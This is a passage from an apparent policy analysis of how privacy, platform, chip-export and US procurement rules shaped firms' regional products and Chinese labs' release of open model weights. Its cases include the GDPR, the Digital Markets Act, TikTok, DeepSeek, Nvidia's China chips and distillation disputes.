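Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the spike, but they didn't discuss the December announcement. Their supporting evidence also fits the purge about as well as it fits the GDPR. They found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also targeting such apps. The apps that left had received fewer updates, as one would expect if Google was removing outdated ones.

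The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also halved. The fall began before the law took effect, either because developers saw the GDPR coming or because the market was getting crowded. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey covers only developers who were subject to the law and still in business, so it is weak evidence about Japan. But it is a rare count of products that companies finished and then withheld, and nobody has a comparable figure for model weights.

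The GDPR probably kept some apps from being released, but the claim that it drove a third of all apps out of the store looks much too strong. Apps are a closer parallel to published weights than newspapers are, because a small developer may decide just once whether to release a product at all, and if they decide against it, people in every country go without it.

### The Digital Markets Act and the EU-only iPhone

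The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the European Commission names as "gatekeepers", very large firms whose services many businesses use to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in yearly European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In September 2023 the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, giving them until March 2024 to comply. Among other things, gatekeepers must let people install apps from outside their own stores and may not combine personal data from separate services without consent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

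In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow rival app stores on the iPhone for the first time, but only in the EU's 27 member states. It checks the country of the owner's account and the location of the phone, and someone who stays outside the EU for too long can no longer install or update apps from those stores.

Keeping two versions was expensive, since Apple said the change had required more than 600 new programming interfaces. Extending it to everyone would have cost far more. Apple charges commissions of up to 30% on sales through its store, and rival stores threaten that income wherever they operate. Its finance chief told investors that the EU brought in about 7% of the App Store's revenue. By limiting the change to the EU, Apple put only that share at risk. In December 2025, when a similar Japanese law took effect, Apple opened iPhones to rival stores in Japan as well. Neither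 law had changed iPhones for American owners, and Japan got the change only because it passed its own law.

The DMA also caused delays. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold several features from Europeans that year, including its new AI tools, Apple Intelligence. It argued that the DMA's requirement to open its systems to competitors could weaken users' privacy and security. Americans got the tools on their iPhones in October 2024, but Europeans had to wait until the end of March 2025. The DMA was probably the main cause, because Mac owners in the EU could use the tools in English from October, and the Commission had made the iPhone's operating system subject to the DMA, but not the Mac's. Translation may explain some of the delay, since French, German and Italian versions also arrived in the March release.

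Meta similarly kept Threads, its competitor to Twitter, out of the EU at first. It launched Threads in about 100 countries, including the United States and Britain, in July 2023. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, attributed the EU delay to the complexity of complying with laws that would take effect the following year. Meta also blocked Europeans who used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Threads drew on people's Instagram accounts, and the DMA's limits on combining data complicated that. When Threads reached the EU in December, Europeans could choose to use it without a profile, for reading only.

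Apple and Meta each brought their delayed services to Europe within about five months of launching them elsewhere. Because they control the accounts and servers those services run through, they could serve the rest of the world while their lawyers worked on the European legal issues.

### TikTok and a rule about ownership

The DMA sets requirements for a company's product, but the American law on TikTok concerned ownership, so redesigning the app could not satisfy it. Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The law did not penalize users, and its immediate threat was to Apple, Google and Oracle, all American companies with a great deal to lose.

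ByteDance refused to sell at first and challenged the law in court. The Supreme Court upheld it two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day, then returned when Donald Trump, about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. He then postponed it several times. The last pause, of 120 days, ended on 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

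The sale closed the day before. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9% (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third (Axios, 2025, *Scoop*). The new company is responsible for Americans' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm, which TikTok said it would retrain on American users' data. ByteDance did not have to give up TikTok anywhere else.

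After a year of threats and postponements, a law that looked like a ban led to a regional version of TikTok with new owners. ByteDance had strong reasons to accept this, because TikTok had well over 100 million American users and the app stores would have cut it off. The deal also required the Chinese government's consent, judging by a White House official's statement that both countries had settled it.

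A similar arrangement for an open-weight model would not require a sale, because an American company can already run and retrain the weights on its own servers. This would not satisfy officials who worry about hidden behaviour in a Chinese-made model, but the American company would control everything else the TikTok deal covers.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 when it released its R1 model. People could download the weights or talk to the model through DeepSeek's free app. Privacy authorities focused on the app, which sent users' conversations to servers in China.

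Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority disagreed, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The American newspaper publisher with no European subsidiary made the same argument, but it was weaker for DeepSeek, which was offering its app directly to Italians. Still, DeepSeek had no Italian office for the authority to pursue, so the authority's practical power was its ability to affect which apps Apple and Google offered.

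South Korea took a softer approach and achieved more. In February its privacy commission announced that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads in the country on the commission's advice. DeepSeek had appointed a Korean representative and admitted paying too little attention to Korean law. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, and had sent their prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, added terms for Korean users to its privacy policy and returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

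Two years earlier, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority had also ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned within a month, with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had good reason to settle quickly because it hoped to sell subscriptions across Europe, whereas DeepSeek's app was free. DeepSeek did make a commitment to Italy's competition authority, which later closed a separate investigation after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

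None of this affected the weights. R1 stayed on Hugging Face under its MIT licence, and Microsoft and Amazon added it to their cloud services in the same week that Italy acted. In March 2025, while new downloads of the app were still suspended in South Korea, DeepSeek published the weights of an improved version of its V3 model, which Koreans could still download. An Italian hospital that installed R1 on its own computers would have sent no data to China, and the GDPR would have applied to the hospital rather than to DeepSeek.

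The two authorities acted on how a service handled its users' data, and DeepSeek could obey or defy them without considering its next release. Their actions therefore don't show how it would respond to an order aimed at a model's weights. Such an order is conceivable, because European data protection authorities jointly concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, since people can sometimes extract that data from it. If a regulator found personal data in a set of weights, the GDPR could apply to the weights themselves, and a new privacy notice would not help.

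### What predicts each response, and where weights fit

The table sorts the cases by how firms responded. DeepSeek appears in three rows because its weights stayed available everywhere, while its app left the Italian stores and returned to the Korean ones with new terms.

| Response | Privacy and platform cases |
|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | DeepSeek's weights; small websites that ignored the GDPR |
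| Comply everywhere | Microsoft's privacy rights |
| Regional version or regional delay | Apple's app stores and AI tools; Threads; TikTok in the United States; DeepSeek's Korean terms |
| Keep the product public but exclude a region | American newspapers, by blocking visitors |
| Withdraw or never release | DeepSeek's app in Italy; apps that developers removed or did not launch |

Microsoft is the only company in the table that applied the strict market's rules everywhere, and the rights it extended cost it little and helped its reputation. Apple faced a rule that would have reduced its commission income in every country if applied worldwide, and it limited the change to the EU. This fits Frankenreiter's finding that companies treat markets differently more often than scholars had assumed. A rule spreads when obeying it abroad costs little or makes the company look good. The cost of running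 two versions seems to matter less, at least for online services that can tell where a user is.

Nobody can split published weights by region, so a lab that publishes them can't follow Apple in limiting a change or delay to the market that made the rule. It can more easily follow Microsoft, by posting the same safety documents for everyone.

How much the company earned in the market mattered in almost every case. The newspapers left Europe because they earned nearly nothing there. ByteDance accepted a minority share of TikTok's American business because it would otherwise have lost the business. Chinese open-weight labs still earn little from Western customers, so they now look more like the newspapers than like ByteDance. But Newsday's block worked because Newsday could see where each visitor was, and a licence that excludes a country includes no such check.

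The newspapers, Apple and OpenAI could all easily reverse their decisions, and most did as soon as the rules became clearer. A lab that holds back its weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published, which gives a cautious lab a reason to wait that Apple and Meta never had. The nearest precedent is the German developers who built an app and then didn't launch it.

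Laws worked fastest against foreign companies when they acted through intermediaries. Italy could not enforce its rules on DeepSeek directly, but DeepSeek's app disappeared from the country's two main app stores. A US law threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties, and TikTok shut down in the US the weekend the law took effect. A similar threat would probably persuade Hugging Face and American cloud providers to drop a Chinese model just as quickly. But companies that had already downloaded the model could keep running it, whereas TikTok stopped working even on phones that had it installed because the app needs ByteDance's servers.

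## How did US chip controls change foreign firms' products and model releases?

US chip controls affect foreign companies through their suppliers, whereas privacy and platform laws affect them through their customers. The United States therefore has power even over companies that depend little on American customers. A Chinese lab with no American users still wants chips designed in California, and a Dutch or Taiwanese manufacturer that sells mostly in Asia still needs American parts, software and machines.

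### How US law covers goods made abroad

US export controls cover goods leaving the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods that have never been there. The rule applies to a product made directly with certain American technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software. The seller then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, before sending the product to particular countries or buyers.

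Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and hires TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. TSMC's factories use American machines, and the designers probably used American software. If the chip is powerful enough, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it to China. If TSMC ignored the rule, it would risk losing the American machines, spare parts and engineers that keep its factories running.

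In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips made to the designs of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, but TSMC took no new orders from it after 15 May and stopped deliveries in mid-September. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same method to advanced AI chips bound for China, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the method to more chipmaking machines. The part covering AI chips still applies worldwide, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

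A separate provision covers foreign goods that contain American parts. It normally applies only when those parts exceed a set share of the product's value, but for some items BIS applies it to any amount of American content.

### ASML and the machines it stopped selling to China

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. It has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew an export licence in 2019. ASML kept selling China its older immersion machines, which can still make quite advanced chips. In October 2022, when the United States barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

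The Dutch government then adopted its own rule, which from September 2023 required ASML to get a licence to export its more advanced immersion machines. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States already controlled. The US rule of December 2024 largely exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments had adopted similar controls.

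The theory of market size would not have predicted this, since China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, well ahead of the United States. But ASML's machines contain American components, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and as a Dutch company it has to obey the Dutch government. American pressure worked mostly by changing Dutch law, a route Bradford calls de jure.

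The controls changed little for ASML's customers outside China. ASML still sells its best machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, while China gets older ones. China's share of ASML's sales at first rose under the controls, from about 14% in 2022, as Chinese chipmakers bought what they still could. Bills from some US senators would go further and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

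### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's chips for China are the clearest example of regional versions built to comply with a chip rule, although Nvidia is a US company and so directly bound by US export law. The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China a chip that calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of these links matters because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia kept the fast calculation, slowed the links below the threshold and continued selling to China.

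| Chip for China | On sale from | What Nvidia reduced | Rule that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | Link speed, to 400 gigabytes per second from the A100's 600 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 2023 | Link speed, to 400 from the H100's 900 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | Calculation speed, to about 15% of the H100's | April 2025 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the first gap by replacing the test of link speed with limits on a chip's total computing speed and its computing speed relative to size. Nvidia's H20 met the new limits, and its large, fast memory suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales in return for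 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold hardly any.

Apple could design its EU app stores around a law that mostly stayed the same, but the rule for Nvidia's chips changed. BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from training the strongest models, so a chip just under the limit gave it a reason to lower the limit. A regional version of this kind lasts only as long as the regulator tolerates it, which for the A800 was about a year.

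The United States has also loosened its limits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The change also covers equivalent and weaker chips, and its conditions include that the chip already be on sale in the United States. Chinese buyers could thus seek the same product Americans had been using, though each sale still needs a licence.

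New US rules could stop further chip sales to China, but they didn't stop labs from training models on chips already in Chinese data centres. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s and wrote its own low-level code to get more out of the slow links between the chips. It published V3's weights in December 2024, fourteen months after the United States had stopped H800 sales, and built R1 on top of V3.

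### Chinese firms and rented chips

A lab that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them. In 2009, and again in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company even if that company is in Singapore or Malaysia, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

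The Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre will give a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting to Chinese companies after it has its chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese retailer or social network can keep renting chips for those.

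"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

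DeepSeek's V3 reportedly took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or just under two months on 2,048 H800s. The same number of chip-hours would take around five months on 750 H100s. V3 is a 2024 model with 671 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is more than three times as large. A lab below the threshold can still fine-tune models or serve a modest number of customers, but it could not train a 2026 flagship in reasonable time. It also could not get around the threshold by combining small rentals in several places, because BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

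The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster confirms the publication date. Some news reports give other dates. The Associated Press story has the rule taking effect immediately upon its announcement on 16 November, but the government had only put the text on display that day. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly has it taking effect in 90 days.

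The 90 days are a grace period for data centres that were already supplying a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) applied the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, which may be how the longer date spread. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day period. The rule is "interim final", meaning that it is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

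The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the suppliers file reports. A Brazilian company that wants chips for its own use now needs American permission because other buyers might pass theirs on.

BIS also deleted a control on model weights that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 but never enforced. It would have covered the weights of advanced closed models and exempted published weights. So the November rule restricts the chips a Chinese lab trains on, but the lab remains free under US export law to publish its models' weights.

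China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A week later the United States added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Most of the others belong to or share a name with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply the listed companies.

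BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven listed entities were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not assert that any diversion had happened. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied diverting chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). The listing does not cover Alibaba itself or its Qwen models, whereas proposals in Washington would list model developers directly. How much the listing hurts Alibaba depends on how much of its overseas computing ran through Apex, which is not publicly known.

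### Later models from Z.ai and Moonshot

The first evidence that the controls affect releases came a week after the rule took effect. Insiders cited by Reuters and The Information, whose reports Cornelißen summarises, said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. They said the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to Reuters' report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would then arrive in mid-2027 or later.

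Moonshot's figure describes the worst case. The rule allows rentals below the threshold, gives existing suppliers until February and lets others apply for licences, though few data-centre owners will want to rely on getting one. The new rule is unlikely to be the only cause of Z.ai's first postponement, since a model due in November would normally have finished most of its training before the rule. Moonshot has more to lose because, according to The Information, Nvidia chips rented abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. These accounts come from unnamed insiders and concern models that do not exist yet, and AI companies also miss deadlines for reasons unrelated to US rules.

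The other cause in the Reuters report is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of hiring experts to write examples or finding good solutions by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build rival models this way, and neither offers its models in China, so the labs accused of doing it have worked through intermediaries or false accounts.

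In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it uses software to detect traffic patterns typical of distillation, such as many accounts asking closely coordinated questions. It also said it checks more carefully who is opening an account and shares what it learns with other labs. It was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

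Those defences seem to have had some effect. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked it, Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta, according to Reuters reporting covered in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A lab that can switch teacher models loses time and perhaps quality, but does not have to stop. The loss would grow if Google and Meta put up similar barriers.

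Nobody outside the labs can yet say how much of the delay comes from chip limits and how much from distillation defences, because both tightened at about the same time and each makes the other harder to work around. Distillation takes a lot of computing, both to train the new model and to sort the answers it learns from. A lab with fewer chips also needs ready-made examples more, since it can do less trial and error. Neither restriction limits publication itself, so Z.ai can post GLM-5.5 on the day it is finished, whether that is in December or in April.

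### Does scarce computing make labs publish?

Chip controls might still indirectly influence whether labs publish model weights. Kyle Chan argues that publication lets a lab use computers other people have paid for, and Cheung and Wang (2026) develop this argument in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that China makes up for this by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models, which reduces developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Liang thinks that dependence is disappearing fast, but it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

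We can test Chan's point about borrowed computers on the invented lab from the discussion of spillovers. With both markets open, the lab earned 80 by keeping its weights private and 74 by publishing them. The 74 came from its own service (60) and from other hosts and new customers (14). Those figures assumed the lab had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay, but we now assume it doesn't.

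| The lab's chips can serve sales worth | Keep the weights private | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | **80** | 74 |
| 70 | 70 | **74** |
| 50 | 50 | **64** |

A lab short of chips gives up less by publishing its weights, because it could not have served some of the customers it loses to other hosts. In this example, publishing is the better choice whenever the lab can serve sales worth less than 74. But the advantage disappears if cheaper hosts force the lab to cut its prices by 28% when it has capacity for 50, or by 7% when it has capacity for 70. Price cuts of this size seem plausible, since rival hosts undercut Z.ai within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3-Flash. A lab with private weights and too many customers could also raise its prices, which would make publishing less attractive.

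The claim that outsiders improve the model is weaker. People have made more than 100,000 derivative models from Qwen, but a version adapted to Portuguese medical records does little to improve Alibaba's next flagship. Labs do get back bug reports, faster software for running their models and the occasional good idea. None of that replaces the thousands of chips needed for the next training run, so outside help mostly eases the shortage of computing power for serving users.

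A lab can give chipmakers its weights privately. Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers early access to its next flagship model so that they could prepare for it. Publishing the weights gives the same opportunity to volunteers and to small chip companies that no lab would bother to contact. This helps the Chinese chip industry and gives the Chinese government a reason to like open weights, but most of the benefit goes to companies other than the lab that pays for the training.

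Individual labs' decisions are also evidence against chip scarcity as the main cause of open releases. All Chinese labs have worked under chip controls since 2022, yet ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen3-Max while publishing most of its smaller models. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API income. Z.ai's flagship was still closed in 2024, two years into the controls, and a product director there attributes the company's later decision to publish weights to the success of DeepSeek's R1. ByteDance is among the richest of these companies and has by far the most users in China, so its choice is consistent with the idea that labs with plenty of computing power keep their weights private, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that a company with so many users does not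 need the publicity.

The link between having few chips and publishing weights is no stronger outside China. Meta published Llama's weights while it was buying more chips than almost any other company, and some American start-ups with far fewer chips have kept their weights private.

The November rule may nevertheless strengthen Chan's argument, because it limits the chips that Chinese labs can rent abroad to serve foreign customers as well as to train models. A Singaporean or American host that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it for its own customers does not appear to need a licence under the rule, since it is not providing computing power to a Chinese company. Publishing the weights and collecting fees from such hosts then becomes one of the few ways Z.ai can earn money from foreign users at scale.

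Longer gaps between flagship models, by contrast, encourage labs to delay publishing weights. A lab that releases a new model every six months loses little by giving the old one away, since customers will soon want the next. If Moonshot has to rely on one model for a year or more, it has a stronger reason to sell access for the first few months and publish the weights afterwards.

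## What has the United States restricted, and what would a wider ban do?

U.S. chip controls limit what foreign labs can train. U.S. restrictions on using finished foreign models so far bind only government bodies and their contractors. Any other American company may download a Chinese open-weight model, run it, sell access to it and pay the lab that made it. Officials and members of Congress have proposed changes, from making companies disclose which models they use to barring Chinese models from American servers. These proposals would reduce a lab's reward for publishing by very different amounts.

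### Rules in force for government buyers

Section 1532 of the defence law for fiscal 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon's systems and devices (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Contractors may not use the models in their work for the Pentagon but may use them for other customers. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer funds or in which it holds at least 20%. The Secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

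The contractor ban extends to models from Chinese developers other than DeepSeek and High Flyer only if the Secretary issues guidance, and this section required him only to consider doing so. Legis1, a service that summarises legislation, describes the section more broadly, as a ban on AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A separate section of the same law orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

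The next restrictions applied to civilian agencies, under a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence's office for intelligence agencies. DHS signed its order on DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, unless they obtain an exception, and that the order exempts national security systems. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry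 response from China* reported that China responded angrily.

The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. This part will be hard to enforce because, for example, an American vendor's customer-service tool may run a retrained DeepSeek model that the vendor never mentions. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expected such products to be difficult to track and noted that the order does not cover private computers or personal use. The order also does not cover other Chinese labs. In September Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations.

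Several states had already restricted DeepSeek on their own equipment. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's order covers state employees' devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would cover other Chinese models too.

These rules do Chinese labs little harm. The Pentagon was never likely to become a large DeepSeek customer, and DeepSeek's weights are as easy to download as before. The rules could have a larger effect through contractors. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere than to maintain two products, as carmakers did with California's emission limits. But it could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi, at least until the Secretary issues guidance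 against those. A ban on one named lab may therefore just move users to other Chinese labs' models.

### Proposals aimed at buyers

The Senate's draft of the annual defence law for fiscal 2027 would revise the DeepSeek ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the draft to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Section 1651, which deals with the ban, would define derivative models. A derivative model is generally one made from another by further training, compression, merging or distillation.

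The definition matters because the current ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek. If an American company retrains R1 on its own data, it can argue that it developed the result. This kind of retraining is common. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Under a narrow definition, contractors could keep using models retrained from DeepSeek's weights, so publishing weights would still let a banned lab's work reach them.

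A definition that fully covered distillation would be much harder to apply. DeepSeek has published small models that it made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so they combine American weights with training data from a Chinese model. A vendor might have to find out whether any of its training text came from a DeepSeek model, and few vendors could prove that none did.

Section 1651 could change or disappear before the bill becomes law, because the House and Senate still have to agree on a final version. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two drafts in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. The Senate draft also has a section on an AI "bill of materials", a list of a product's components, which would help agencies find out which models they are buying.

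Other bills also target buyers, including the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House. An older Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would remove the DeepSeek app from federal agencies, but the DHS order has largely made it unnecessary. A third bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

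In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make private companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reprint of that report, describes a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. It was not clear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, told Reuters that it runs mostly American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American hosts.

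Disclosure would put more pressure on well-known consumer brands than on small start-ups, and those brands are also among the companies large enough to owe a lab money under the new licences. The policy could also backfire, because a public list of large American companies that rely on Qwen would be good advertising for Alibaba in Brazil or Indonesia.

### Proposals aimed at hosts and developers

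One idea reported in July 2026 would make American companies legally liable for the Chinese models they host. Its effect would depend on what the hosts were liable for. If they were liable only for proven harm caused by a model, Amazon could test the model, buy insurance and keep hosting it. If a host were liable for the lab's use of distillation, it could not reduce the risk, because it cannot inspect how the lab trained the model. It would probably drop the model, as Apple and Google dropped TikTok. Hugging Face would have an even harder time, since other people have uploaded tens of thousands of models derived from Chinese ones.

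In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated broader draft rules against Chinese open models inside the government. It relied on its authority over technology supply chains, probably the same authority it had used a year earlier to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to Americans. Officials who feared for innovation blocked the drafts. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the account of the blocked drafts to a July 2026 Axios report. Some opponents of the rules have since left the administration. An Axios source described the current approach as "slower and more durable" and listed procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies.

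The main proposal aimed at developers would put them on the Entity List. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June, citing Reuters, that the administration had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. American officials accuse DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

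Pressure grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese labs found to have stolen intellectual property this way. China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures.

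By mid-October, the United States had listed no lab over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November it listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over chip diversion. A rule on rented overseas computing that took effect the same month restricts training but not publication.

### Why the government can hardly ban downloads

Export law controls what leaves the United States. An American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it, so the Commerce Department's export rules do not apply. They could apply when someone in Kenya downloads the same file from an American server. But the rules exempt published information, meaning software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and this normally includes a file on a public website.

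This exemption helps third countries more than it helps Americans. Hugging Face's foreign users can download weights without an export licence because the weights are public. If the department removed weights from the exemption, Hugging Face might have to check every downloader or block foreign users. Labs would then upload their weights to Chinese platforms, and developers in Nairobi would have to download them there.

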